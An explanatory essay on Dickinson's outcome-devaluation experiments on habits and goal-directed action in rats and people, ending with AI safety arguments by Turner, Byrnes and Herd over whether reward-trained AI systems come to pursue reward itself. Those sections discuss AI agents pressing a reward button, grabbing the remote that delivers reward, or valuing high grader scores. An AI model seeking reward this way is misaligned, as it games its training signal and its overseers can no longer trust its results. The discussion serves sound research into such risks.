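# Dickinson's outcome-devaluation experiments and whether trained AI systems pursue reward

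## The rat experiments of 1980 to 1985

Developers train many AI systems by reward. The system produces some behaviour, such as an answer or a piece of code, and a grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, gives it a numerical score called the reward. The training algorithm uses the reward to make that behaviour more or less likely. Training produces a policy, the system's mapping from situations to actions. An increase in rewarded behaviour doesn't show why the system produces it. The system might want the reward, or something that usually came with the reward, such as code that works. Or it might want nothing and repeat the behaviour in situations where training strengthened it.

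Psychologists argued over the same question about animals for much of the twentieth century. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson, at the University of Cambridge, then found a good way to test it. They trained rats to press a lever for food, made the food repellent, and checked whether the rats still pressed. This procedure is called outcome devaluation, where the outcome is whatever an action produces. Rats with a little training pressed less, but rats with a lot of training pressed about as much as rats that still liked the food. People on different sides of the debate about what AI systems want now cite these experiments.

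### Two accounts of a lever press

The older account goes back to the law of effect, which Edward Thorndike set out in 1911. When a rat presses a lever and food follows, the food strengthens a link between the rat's situation and the press. The next time the rat is in that box, the sight of the lever triggers the press. The rat need not know that pressing produces food. Clark Hull built a general theory of behaviour on such links in the 1940s. Edward Tolman had already argued in 1932 that the rat instead learns that pressing leads to food, and presses because it expects the food and wants it.

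*Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006) illustrates the difference with a light switch. Someone may flip the switch because they want to read and know it will turn on the light. They may also flip it automatically on entering any dark room, and keep doing so after the switch has broken. While the light works, an onlooker cannot tell which is happening. The same is true of a hungry rat in a box with a working lever, because both accounts predict that it will press the lever.

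Researchers still use Dickinson's terms for the two cases. A goal-directed action depends on the animal knowing what the action produces and on how much it wants that product now. A habit is an action that the situation triggers, regardless of how much the animal now wants the outcome. A rat has no reason to press a lever for pellets if it doesn't know that pressing produces them, or if it knows but finds them disgusting. An experimenter can therefore leave the rat's knowledge of the lever alone, change only how much it wants the food, and see whether the pressing changes too.

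### How the procedure works

In training, a hungry rat first learns that food arrives in a recess in the chamber wall, and then that pressing a lever delivers a sucrose pellet. Psychologists call the pellet a reinforcer when referring to how it strengthens lever pressing.

The experimenter then gives the rat an aversion to the pellets, without any lever pressing. The rat eats some pellets and soon afterwards receives an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it ill. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) report in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* that rats in the early work ate fewer of the pellets over several such pairings. In his 1982 experiments, Adams delivered these free pellets in the training chamber so that a change of surroundings would not interfere with the aversion.

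The experimenters then return the lever, but pressing it no longer produces pellets. This is called an extinction test. If the lever still delivered the nauseating pellets, their bad taste would punish pressing, and even a rat acting purely from habit would press less. The experimenters couldn't tell it from a rat with a goal in mind. Without pellets, the rat never has the chance to learn that pressing the lever brings something disgusting. If it still presses less than other rats, it must have combined two things it learned separately: that the lever produces these pellets, and that these pellets are now bad.

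Any rat will press less when pressing stops producing food, so a drop in pressing means little without a comparison group. Adams's control rats in 1982 went into the same chambers, received no pellets there, and were then injected with harmless saline. These rats had never been ill in the chamber, a small weakness because rats that have been ill somewhere might be less active there for reasons unrelated to the pellets. The experiments in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981) avoided this problem. Adams and Dickinson gave every rat a second kind of food that did not depend on the lever. Some rats then acquired an aversion to the food they had pressed for, and the controls acquired one to the other food, so both groups had been ill.

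A final test, called reacquisition, restores the pellets to check whether the aversion took hold. A rat might press at full rate in extinction simply because it still likes sucrose. If so, it should work for sucrose again as soon as the lever delivers some. If it presses less than the controls, the aversion was real. The test cannot show whether the earlier pressing was habitual because, as Nelson points out, low pressing at this stage can come either from a rat avoiding a bad outcome or from punishment of a habit.

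Dickinson later found that getting ill after eating something may not be enough to change how hard a rat will work for it. In experiments that Balleine and colleagues summarise, thirsty rats pressed a lever for sucrose in a single session and were made ill with lithium chloride immediately afterwards. Only the rats that later tasted the sucrose again pressed less in the extinction test. The proposed explanation is that illness changes how the sucrose will taste, and the rat finds this out by tasting it. Robert Rescorla then got a devaluation effect from a single pairing without a second taste, so re-tasting is not always necessary.

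Balleine and colleagues tried to reconcile the results by training 16 rats to perform a lever press and a chain pull in sequence, with sucrose following the second action. Rats that fell ill straight after the session performed the second action less, but the first as much as before. In a follow-up experiment, tasting the sucrose again reduced the first action too. An animal that keeps working for a devalued food may therefore not yet have discovered that it dislikes the food. Repeatedly pairing the food with illness guards against this, because the animal tastes the food again at the start of each new pairing. The problem also seems unlikely to explain a difference between lightly and heavily trained rats that have had the same aversion treatment.

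### The results, from 1980 to 1985

The first experiment supported the stimulus-response account. Adams (1980) trained rats over five days to press for sucrose pellets. In the first session, every press produced a pellet (continuous reinforcement). In the other four, each lasting 30 minutes, a pellet became available about once a minute and the next press collected it. He then made some of the rats averse to the pellets. In extinction, when no pellets were delivered, these rats pressed as much as the controls. They pressed less in the reacquisition test, when pellets were available again, which showed that they had acquired the aversion even though it had not affected their pressing in extinction.

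A year later, Adams and Dickinson got the opposite result in two experiments. Their rats earned 50 pellets at one per press, and another 50 on a schedule that rewarded one press in nine on average. Rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less in extinction than rats with an aversion to the other food. A pure stimulus-response theory cannot explain this, because the link between lever and press was equally strong in both groups and nothing had happened at the lever to weaken it in one of them. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, accordingly treats the law of effect as one way of understanding habits and no longer as a complete theory of learned action.

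In the 1981 paper, devaluation reduced pressing by rats that had earned about 100 pellets. The paper contains no evidence that overtraining turns actions into habits, though writers often cite it for that claim. The comparison of limited with extended training appeared the following year, in a paper that Adams published alone.

Adams (1982) reported five experiments. The best known compared rats that had earned 100 pellets with rats that had earned 500, with every press producing a pellet. Later authors often quote these figures, and Nelson confirms them. After devaluation, the 100-pellet rats pressed significantly less than their controls, while the 500-pellet rats pressed at about the same rate as theirs. When the pellets returned in the reacquisition test, rats whose pellets had been devalued pressed less than controls in both training conditions, so the heavily trained rats had also learned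 to dislike the pellets.

When every press earns a pellet, though, a rat that has earned five times as many pellets has also pressed five times as often. Adams ran further groups to separate the number of pellets from the number of presses. The table lists the groups Nelson describes. The press totals are approximate, calculated from the schedules.

| Training | Pellets earned | Presses | Less pressing after devaluation? |
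|---|---|---|---|
| Every press pays | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| Every press pays | 500 | 500 | No |
| 50 pellets with every press paying, then one press in nine; 2 days | 100 | 500 | Yes |
| The same schedule, spread over 10 days | 100 | 500 | No |
| 50 pellets with every press paying, then one press in ten; one further session | 100 | 550 | Yes |
| The same schedule, nine further sessions | 500 | 4,550 | No |
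| 50 pellets with every press paying, nine sessions of free pellets without the lever, then one press in ten | 100, plus the free ones | 550 | No |

Repetition alone does not seem to make a habit. Rats that had pressed about 500 times in two days were still sensitive to devaluation of the pellets. The rats in the last row had pressed no more often than the rats two rows above them, but had eaten many free pellets in between, and devaluation did not affect their pressing. Nelson takes this to mean that exposure to the food helps remove the sensitivity. That may be right, but the rats with free pellets had also spent many more sessions in the chamber, and the 10-day group lost its sensitivity with no extra pellets at all. The design therefore does not fully separate the amount of food from the spacing of the training. Later theories differ on why practice has this effect.

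Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams (1983) turned from the amount of training to the rule that connects presses with pellets. A ratio schedule pays for a certain number of presses. An interval schedule pays for the first press after a certain time has passed. In the "random" versions that they used, the number or the time varies unpredictably around an average. The practical difference lies in what a rat gains by working harder. On a ratio schedule that pays for one press in ten, going from 10 presses a minute to 20 doubles the income from one pellet a minute to two. On a random interval schedule with an average wait of *T* minutes, a rat pressing at random moments *B* times a minute earns roughly

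$$r = \frac{1}{T + 1/B}$$

pellets a minute. With *T* at one minute, 10 presses a minute bring in about 0.91 pellets and 20 presses bring in about 0.95. The extra effort earns next to nothing.

After initial training in which every press earned a pellet, the rats had two sessions on either a ratio or an interval schedule and earned 30 pellets in each session. Devaluation reduced pressing in the ratio rats but made no difference in the interval rats. The schedules can also differ in the share of presses that earn a pellet and in the wait between pellets, so the experimenters included two yoked groups, in which the performance of one set of rats fixed the conditions for another. One yoked group worked on a ratio schedule that matched the interval rats' chance of earning a pellet per press. The other worked on an interval schedule that matched the ratio rats' gaps between pellets. Devaluation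 reduced pressing in both ratio groups and in neither interval group, so neither the chance of earning a pellet nor the wait between pellets explains the result.

These rats lost their sensitivity after only 60 pellets beyond the initial training, so extended training is not the only way to produce a habit. The finding also helps explain the puzzling result from 1980. Those rats had trained on an interval schedule at about one pellet a minute, or around 120 pellets after the first day, which is much closer to the 100-pellet condition of 1982 than to the 500-pellet one. The schedule, perhaps helped by the spreading of training over five days, is a more likely cause of the 1980 result than the amount of training.

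Dickinson reconciled Tolman's and Thorndike's accounts in 1985, in *Actions and habits: the development of behavioural autonomy*. In a lightly trained rat, lever pressing depends on what the rat knows about the lever and how much it wants the food, as Tolman had held. With further training the pressing becomes autonomous, meaning that it no longer follows changes in the value of the food, and Thorndike's link describes it better. Persistence after devaluation has since become the standard sign of a habit, and Smith and Graybiel (2014), in *Investigating habits*, call it a defining mark. The sign is somewhat awkward because it is the absence of a difference between two groups, and an experiment can fail to find a difference for mundane reasons, such as having too few animals. The reacquisition test addresses one of those reasons, a failed aversion, but not the others.

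### Why the devalued rats still pressed

Even the lightly trained rats, which pressed less than the controls, kept pressing a lever whose only known product was a food that had made them ill. Butterfill (2022), in *Lecture 02*, presents this as a small puzzle for his philosophy students. Devaluation should not affect the pressing if it is a habit, and should leave the rat no reason to press at all if it is goal-directed.

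Dickinson argues that "habitual" describes a process that produces an action, and that two processes can contribute to the same action at once. The rat presses less because of what it knows about the pellets, but the association between the chamber and pressing keeps some of the pressing going, whatever the pellets are worth. Dickinson recalled in 2016 that he and Adams had noticed this remaining pressing in their early experiments and suspected that it was habit.

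The leftover pressing alone would be weak evidence for the two-process reading. An incomplete aversion would also produce it, since a rat that finds the pellets only somewhat unpleasant might still press a little for them. So would a mixture of animals. If half the rats stopped pressing and half continued at full rate, the group average would drop moderately even though no single rat was under two influences. The effect of further training makes the two-process reading more convincing. If a habit grows alongside the goal-directed process and gradually takes over, the gap between devalued rats and controls should shrink with practice and eventually close, as it did in the 500-pellet rats of 1982.

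Later brain research supports the same conclusion. Smith and Graybiel review experiments in which researchers damaged or switched off brain regions, including the dorsolateral striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps to control learned movements. Behaviour that would normally have been insensitive to the value of its outcome became sensitive to it again. Permanent damage is hard to interpret because it may have stopped the habit from forming. But temporarily silencing another region, the infralimbic cortex, had the same effect on habits that were already established. Those animals had apparently kept their knowledge of what the action produced and could use it again once the habit was suppressed.

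## Why practice produces habits, and when it does not

Adams's comparisons suggest that repetition alone does not turn an action into a habit, so something else about long training must matter. Psychologists have looked at how much of the food the rat has eaten, whether it can still tell that harder work earns more food, and how much attention it pays to what it is doing.

### Eating the food many times

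Adams favoured the first of these ideas, because free pellets seemed to make his rats insensitive without any extra pressing. Dickinson's group followed it up in 1995, using hunger instead of illness to change what the pellets were worth. They trained hungry rats to press for pellets and then tested some of them when they were no longer hungry. A goal-directed rat should press less in that state, since it has less use for food. The rats did so only if they had already eaten the pellets while not hungry. Psychologists call it incentive learning when an animal finds out what a food is worth in a given state by eating it in that state.

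After extended training, eating the pellets while not hungry no longer reduced the rats' lever pressing. A second experiment traced this to their greater experience of eating pellets while hungry, rather than of earning them with the lever. In a third experiment, overtrained rats were given more pellets to eat while not hungry, and they then pressed less. Their pressing had still depended on the food's value, but they had needed more evidence that the value had changed.

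The same devaluation treatment can be enough to make a lightly trained rat dislike the food but too weak to do so in a heavily trained one, which will then appear to act from habit. This probably doesn't explain Adams's result, because the reacquisition test showed that his 500-pellet rats had learned to dislike the food.

### Working harder for the same food

Dickinson argued in 1985 that practice produces habits by hiding the connection between effort and food. Suppose one lever press in ten delivers a food pellet. A rat new to the lever might press 5 times in one minute and 20 times in the next, getting an average of half a pellet in the first minute and two in the second. It experiences more food when it presses faster. With practice it settles at a steady 20 presses a minute, and every minute brings about two pellets. The schedule hasn't changed, but the rat no longer finds out what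 happens when it slows down. On an interval schedule, extra presses earn almost no extra food from the start, which would explain why habits form so quickly there.

Pérez and Dickinson, in *A theory of actions and habits*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. In their model, the correlation between the rate of pressing and the rate of reward determines the strength of goal-directed control. The strength of the habit comes from prediction errors at moments when food closely follows a press. A prediction error is the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. The model adds the two strengths to give the total strength of the response.

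The correlation account also helps explain why rats that work for two different foods on two levers tend to stay goal-directed however long they train. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues discuss one proposal in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, which is that choosing between the levers keeps the correlation high and keeps the foods in the rat's mind. However, Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, trained rats on two responses, each with its own signal, and found that both could become habits when they earned the same food.

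Fixed-interval schedules are harder for the correlation account to explain. They make food available after a constant wait, whereas random-interval schedules vary the wait. Pressing more earns about equally little extra food on both schedules, so by this account habits should form about equally fast. But according to *Sustaining temporal attention prevents habit expression during operant learning in rats*, fixed intervals resist habit formation and random ones encourage it. *Habit formation viewed as structural change in the behavioral network* also cites a comparison of the two schedules in mice as evidence against the account.

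### Attention and predictable food

*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes experiments in which Thrailkill, Bouton and colleagues used a tone to signal when pressing a lever could earn rats food. During each 30-second tone, the first press after an unpredictable wait, averaging 30 seconds, earned a pellet. Presses outside the tone earned nothing. The rats trained for 4, 22 or 66 sessions before the experimenters made the pellets repellent. Even after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, this devaluation reduced pressing. By contrast, when rats can press for food throughout a session, about 360 rewarded presses can be enough to form a habit.

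The correlation account could explain this result. A rat that presses and eats during the tone, and does little of either outside it, experiences a strong correlation between the two no matter how long it trains. But the experimenters then produced a habit with the same kind of tone by giving rats at least one chance to earn a pellet in every tone. In the original arrangement, about half of the tones had ended without a pellet. Rats that could earn pellets in only half the tones remained goal-directed, although both groups had the same number of rewarded presses. The result was similar with 6-second tones and a much richer schedule.

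Bouton explains the difference with the Pearce-Hall model, a theory of conditioning in which animals pay attention to a cue while they are unsure what will follow it. Once the tone reliably predicts food, the rat has no reason to attend closely to the tone or to its own pressing, and the pressing becomes automatic. If food comes only half the time, each trial is a little surprising, so the rat keeps paying attention.

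I would expect predictable food to produce habits everywhere if that were the whole story, and it does not.

When the signal was the lever itself, which slid into the box at the start of each trial, the rats formed habits even if only half of the trials ended in food. Bouton has no full explanation for this. Random-interval food is also less predictable than fixed-interval food, yet it produces habits more easily. *Sustaining temporal attention* suggests that the effort of attending matters separately from predictability. On a fixed 60-second schedule, a rat has to keep track of time. Rats given cues that made this unnecessary formed habits, although the food was no more predictable.

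If a habit is an action that the animal has stopped attending to, a surprise should make the action goal-directed again, and it does. Bouton's group trained rats until their lever pressing was habitual, then gave half of them a single session in which the lever delivered sucrose pellets instead of the usual grain, or grain instead of sucrose. Devaluing the original pellets then reduced pressing in these rats but not in the others. Eating unfamiliar pellets in the home cage for half an hour just before the test had the same effect, so the surprise did not have to come from the lever.

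A change of surroundings also restores sensitivity to devaluation. Steinfeld and Bouton gave rats a little training in one chamber and then much more in a second chamber that looked, smelled and felt different. After devaluation, the rats pressed from habit in the second chamber but were goal-directed in the first. In a similar experiment, rats were also goal-directed in a third chamber where they had never pressed for food. Bouton concludes that a habit suppresses the rat's knowledge of the outcome in one setting but leaves that knowledge intact. He therefore objects to Pérez and Dickinson's assumption that habit learning erases it.

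### Cached values and planning

Computer scientists arrived at a similar distinction through reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn from reward which actions to take. A model-based learner learns what each action leads to and what each result is worth, then uses both to calculate the value of an action when it has to choose. A model-free learner instead keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action has brought, called a cached value, and picks the action with the highest one.

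Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, give the standard rule for updating a cached value. Leaving out rewards further in the future, it is

$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + \eta\,(r - Q_{\text{old}})$$

where *Q* is the cached value, *r* is the reward that has just arrived, and *η* is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

Suppose a rat has learned that pressing a lever always brings a pellet worth 1, so the cached value of pressing is 1. An experimenter then makes the pellet repellent while the rat is away from the lever, lowering the pellet's worth to −1. A model-based rat multiplies the chance that pressing brings a pellet by the pellet's current worth, so it values pressing at −1 before it touches the lever again. The cached value is still 1 because the learning rule changes it only when the rat presses.

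In the extinction test, each press brings a reward of 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the cached value drops by a tenth with each press, from 1 to 0.9 after one press, 0.59 after five and about 0.35 after ten. A control rat that still likes the pellets starts from the same cached value, which declines in the same way. The two rats therefore press equally often, which Dickinson took as the mark of a habit.

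If the lever delivered the repellent pellets, each press would bring −1 instead. The cached value would fall below zero after seven presses and reach about −0.3 after ten. Real rats show the same contrast. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019) point out in *Hierarchical Action Control* that overtrained animals ignore devaluation only in extinction, and quickly reduce an action when it produces the devalued food.

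To explain why practice would make a rat rely on cached values, Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in 2005 that the brain has both a model-free system and a planning system, and uses whichever is more certain. As Carvalho and colleagues explain, cached values take a lot of experience to become accurate, so planning has the advantage early on. After long training, the cached values are reliable, while planning still suffers from errors in the simulation.

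In *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011) emphasise the time that planning takes. In their model, planning is worthwhile only if better information might improve the choice by enough to make up for the reward lost while thinking. They simulated an animal that pressed a lever and then checked a food tray for a reward whose value later fell from 1 to −1. When devaluation came after 40 trials, the animal was still planning, and its preference for pressing vanished at once. When devaluation came after 240 trials, the animal had stopped planning, and its behaviour did not change straight away.

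The model also reproduces the result with two levers. If two foods are equally good, the cached values of the two actions stay close together, so planning remains useful and the animal stays goal-directed even after 240 trials. With one lever, the animal soon learns that pressing is clearly better than the alternative, so planning becomes less useful. The model also predicts that planning will return during a long extinction test, because the animal loses less by waiting when no food is coming. Watson and colleagues cite an experiment in which goal-directed responding did return late in the test.

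Other findings fit this model less well. In the model, a richer supply of food should favour habits because time spent thinking means more food missed, but Watson and colleagues list evidence that leaner schedules may produce habits sooner. Bouton doubts that existing reinforcement-learning models can explain why context matters so much, or why predictable food produces habits but unpredictable food does not, even with the same number of rewarded presses.

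It is also unclear whether a cached value is a habit. Thorndike's link is only a tendency to respond and contains no estimate of reward. Miller and colleagues, as summarised by Watson and colleagues, argue that cached values belong with goal-directed behaviour because they still track how good an action is, and that habits come from repetition alone. Adams's rats that pressed 500 times in two days are a difficulty for that view, because they stayed sensitive to devaluation. The devaluation test can't settle the question, because an animal with a cached value and an animal with only Thorndike's link both fail it.

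Passing the devaluation test is also ambiguous, because a learner can pass without working through a sequence of steps. It can store which situations usually follow its present one, and how soon, without storing how good they are. Carvalho and colleagues call this a successor representation. Such a learner multiplies its stored expectation that pressing leads to a pellet by the pellet's current worth. When the pellet's worth falls to −1, so does the value of pressing.

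A successor representation would fail if the route changed instead of the reward. Momennejad and colleagues tested this on people in 2017, as Carvalho and colleagues describe. The participants learned two sequences of images, one ending in $10 and the other in $1. Then, without seeing the starting images again, some learned that the two payoffs had swapped, and others learned that the middle images now led to the opposite endings. Either way, they should have switched to the other starting image. A full planner would adjust to both changes, a cached-value learner to neither, and a successor representation only to the swapped payoffs. People adjusted to both but did better with the swapped payoffs, which suggests that they combined planning with stored predictions. A rat that stops pressing for bad pellets has therefore used what it knows about the outcome, but it may not have planned.

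### How often overtraining works in animals

Keramati and colleagues write that "a lengthy series of studies" replicated Adams's finding. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, also refer to numerous demonstrations in rats. Watson and colleagues are more cautious, reporting that the overtraining effect has been hard to replicate on ratio schedules, the kind Adams used in 1982, and that laboratories trying to produce habits tend to use a narrow procedure with one lever, one food, a random-interval schedule and a taste aversion.

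A recent successful experiment followed most of that recipe. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) trained 27 mice to press for a flavoured liquid food on an interval schedule averaging 30 seconds, for either two or seven days. Before a 10-minute test, they let each mouse drink its fill of either the flavour it had worked for or another flavour. The mice with two days of training pressed less if they had just drunk the flavour they had worked for, and the mice with seven days did not. The difference between the groups was highly significant, so the result does not rest only on finding no effect in the overtrained mice.

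Rats trained on ratio schedules, by contrast, can remain sensitive to devaluation after long training. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had worked for alcohol for at least 100 sessions still pressed less if they drank some beforehand. More training can even increase sensitivity at first. The rats in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* ignored devaluation after two or eight sessions but responded to it after 16. Balleine and Dezfouli warn that an animal may fail the devaluation test because it is confused or has forgotten something. A rat that has not yet learned what the lever does would also fail.

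It is therefore fair to call the effect well replicated for a single action on an interval schedule, but that claim is much weaker for the ratio schedules on which Adams compared 100 pellets with 500.

### Attempts to produce habits in people

In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported the first overtraining effect in humans. Their 31 participants pressed keys for two snacks over one day or three, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. The one-day group then pressed the key for that snack less, while the three-day group kept pressing it.

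De Wit and colleagues tried to produce stronger habits through longer training in five experiments and failed each time. In one, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. Some had 6 training trials and others had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrode on one wrist, which made the pedal for that side pointless, and checked who still pressed it. The students who trained longer did not show stronger habits. The other four experiments were a version with loud noises, a task where people had to withhold responses to devalued rewards, and two attempts to repeat the Tricomi study.

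Pool and colleagues then repeated the Tricomi study at several laboratories, and Gera and colleagues repeated it with brain scanning. Neither group found an effect of training length. But both noticed that most participants had barely changed their behaviour after devaluation, even with one day of training. They suggested that the task creates habits so quickly that two more days of training have no further effect.

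*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) suggests that many of those people kept pressing simply because they still wanted the snack. They could take their winnings home and eat them later, so being full was no reason to stop. To test this, the researchers had 107 students earn pictures of gold bars and diamonds that were worth money, then told them that one of the two would now cost them money. Most participants sharply reduced their pressing for it. The analysis classed 71 people as strong adjusters and 36 as weaker ones. Strong adjusters made up 40 of the 52 people with three days of training but only 31 of the 55 with one day, the opposite of what we would expect if longer training made the pressing habitual.

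People who disliked the devalued outcome more also changed their behaviour more, and the researchers found the same pattern when they reanalysed data from Pool's and Gera's studies. The correlations were modest, between about 0.2 and 0.32, so weak devaluation probably explains some of the apparent habits but not all. Telling people that an outcome now costs money may also make them think about it more than a full stomach would. Still, the results make it hard to believe that one day of key pressing gave most participants a habit as strong as it could get.

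Practice does affect people's responses when they have to respond quickly. Watson and colleagues describe an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which participants learned which of four keys went with each of four images, some with brief training and others with 4,000 trials over four days. The experimenters then swapped two of the keys. The heavily trained participants tended to press the old key when they had only 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare, but pressed the right one when they had longer. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports a similar bias in responses made after about half a second to a second, and the bias had largely disappeared by three seconds. These tasks change the correct response rather than the value of an outcome, so they don't replicate Adams's experiment. But they suggest that a devaluation test without time pressure might miss a habit in people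 because they have time to notice the old response coming and stop it.

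## Four views on whether trained AI systems pursue reward

An overtrained rat that presses a lever for food it dislikes has learned from reward, but it doesn't want the food at that moment. AI safety researchers disagree about whether training will leave AI systems in a similar state, give them ordinary goals, or make them want reward itself. Alex Turner, Steven Byrnes, and Seth Herd have each given a different answer, and Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris have together given a fourth. Only Byrnes cites Dickinson's experiments. Herd uses the distinction between habits and goal-directed action, and the others argue from how AI training works.

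### Turner: reward shapes the agent

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. Given the choice, such an agent would skip a pizza and get the reward that normally comes from eating it, rather than eat the pizza and get no reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that training by reward does not generally produce such agents.

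Suppose someone goes out for pizza, thinking that it will be fun to see their friends, that the shop is nearby, and that the slice in front of them is theirs to eat. When they take a bite, the taste triggers reward in the brain. Learning then strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite, which were about friends, shops and pizza. It would most directly strengthen a desire for reward if the person had already been thinking about their reward circuitry. Similarly, a robot that gets reward for putting trash in a can becomes better at noticing trash and picking it up. If it later works out that a button delivers the reward, its training has given it no particular reason to press the button.

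In REINFORCE, the simplest of the policy-gradient algorithms that Turner has in mind, the update after each action is

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where *π(a|s)* is the probability that the policy takes action *a* in situation *s*, *θ* stands for the numbers inside the network that set this probability, *R* is the reward and *η* is the learning rate. The gradient term is the direction in which to change the numbers to make the action more likely. The reward sets how far to move in that direction. A reward of 2 doubles the step, a reward of 0 leaves the network as it was, and a negative reward makes the action less likely. The policy itself sees only *s*, which need not include the reward.

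Turner argues that selecting for agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that want it, because training selects just as strongly for wanting anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, agents that want to reach red objects do as well as agents that want reward. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes but did not produce people who care about that above all. Turner also expects a capable robot that cares about trash to leave the reward button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to care about something else.

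Turner has narrowed the argument since he published it. In November 2022 he withdrew the claim that policy gradients always strengthen the computations that preceded reward. He now says that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. In September 2023 he added that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, including REINFORCE and PPO, which developers have often used on language models. He had not analysed what happens when reward training starts from a pretrained language model, the case that matters most today. He also concedes in a footnote that most people would probably rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. He doesn't equate pleasure with the brain's reward signal, but the example fits poorly with a definition based on this kind of choice.

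The overtrained rats support Turner's view because they show that reward can produce behaviour that isn't directed at a goal. The lightly trained rats are harder to explain if reward only strengthens actions, because they used their knowledge that the lever produced pellets when the pellets lost their value. Still, a rat that wants sucrose isn't a reward optimizer either, so Turner's conclusion is compatible with both results.

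### Byrnes: wanting what came before the reward

Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion about agents that plan, which Turner's later note leaves out. The agent in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* learns a model of the world and learns to estimate how much reward each situation will bring. It cannot look up the true reward for a plan it is only imagining, so it judges the plan by these estimates, which Byrnes calls the agent's desires. A separate learning process corrects them whenever the actual reward differs from what the agent expected. Together, the planner and this learning process form a system that maximizes reward, but the planner itself pursues whatever it currently desires.

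Byrnes expects desires to attach mostly to things in the world, partly because of timing. If the learning process gives credit to whatever came just before an unexpected reward, the reward itself comes slightly too late to get credit. His other main reason is a principle he calls "finders keepers". A child learns that candy brings a reward of, say, 1. Once the child expects 1, the prediction error is 1 − 1 = 0 and the learning stops. Years later the child finds out that candy works by setting off certain signals in the brain. These signals predict the same reward, but there is no error left to correct, so they don't become desirable. Psychologists call a similar effect blocking. An animal that already expects food after a tone learns little about a light that later comes on with the tone.

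Some desire for reward could still develop. Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive, wanting more reward if nothing else is at stake, from a strong one, wanting only reward. He thinks the weak drive is the more likely problem. He considers it an open question whether a robot would try to grab a remote control that delivers its reward.

Byrnes discusses the animal experiments in *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, which cites Adams's 1982 paper and draws heavily on reviews by Dickinson and Balleine. Dickinson read an early draft and criticised it severely. In one experiment, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and to pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices. The rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain, although sugar water would have been the better choice for a thirsty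 animal. Rats that had drunk sugar water while thirsty before the training strongly preferred the lever.

Dickinson once made a similar mistake on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and threw up that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for more watermelon. He felt sick only when he got close to the stalls, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. He had made a sensible plan to get something he no longer liked. This supports Byrnes's account, because both Dickinson and the thirsty rats were acting on outdated estimates of value from past experience.

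A salt experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge had the opposite result. Their rats had learned to dread a small stick that popped out of the wall just before a squirt of extremely salty water. When injections made the rats crave salt, apparently for the first time in their lives, they ran to the stick and gnawed it. Byrnes's best guess is that inborn circuits check the body's need for salt and can change what a rat wants without any new experience. A language model has no bodily needs that could change its desires this way.

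Other parts of Byrnes's argument also apply imperfectly to language models. The argument assumes an agent that keeps learning while it acts, but developers usually fix a language model's weights before releasing it. "Finders keepers" also depends on which idea the agent learns first. A child discovers candy long before neuroscience, but a language model has read about graders and test scores before its reward training begins, so the idea of a high score could receive credit from the first rewarded answer onwards.

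### Herd: good planners will aim for reward

Herd, who studied dopamine and decision-making as a neuroscientist, thinks capable planners will pursue reward. He was answering the question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, which grew out of a dispute between Turner and the pseudonymous writer Gwern. Gwern held that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms.

Herd accepts Turner's account for simple model-free learners, which he likens to habits. But he argues that a planner that accurately estimates the total reward from each action will choose the action that brings the most. He thinks people already do this, but badly. Most people say they would refuse to enter Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give them a lifetime of wonderful simulated experiences. Herd suggests that they vividly imagine the suffering of the family they would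 leave behind, and that this outweighs all the pleasures they imagine less vividly. He expects a more rational person to count future reward more fully.

One reply is that many clear-headed people knowingly give up pleasure for something they care about more, so intelligence can't push people very strongly towards reward. A deeper disagreement is about whether a capable agent's estimates are accurate even for plans it has never tried. Herd's conclusion follows if they are. Byrnes's agent also picks the plan with the highest expected reward, but its expectations come from experience, and it has never taken control of its own grader. The thirsty rats, which had to learn by tasting, had poor estimates for a case they hadn't tried. A language model might do better, because it can also learn from text.

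Herd also argues that a model-free system can follow a current goal. It needs to have encountered behaviour that achieves the goal, to receive the goal as part of its input, and to generalize well enough to combine the two. Neuroscientists would call the result goal-directed, because the behaviour changes when the goal does. This fits the successor representation, which lets a learner pass the devaluation test without planning step by step. Herd's argument also means that Turner's conclusion may not hold even when restricted to model-free training. Herd acknowledges that his case rests on theory, not experiments. He also doubts that much in AI safety depends on this question, because he expects developers to turn language models into agents with explicit goals.

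### Mallen and Shlegeris: different motives, equal scores

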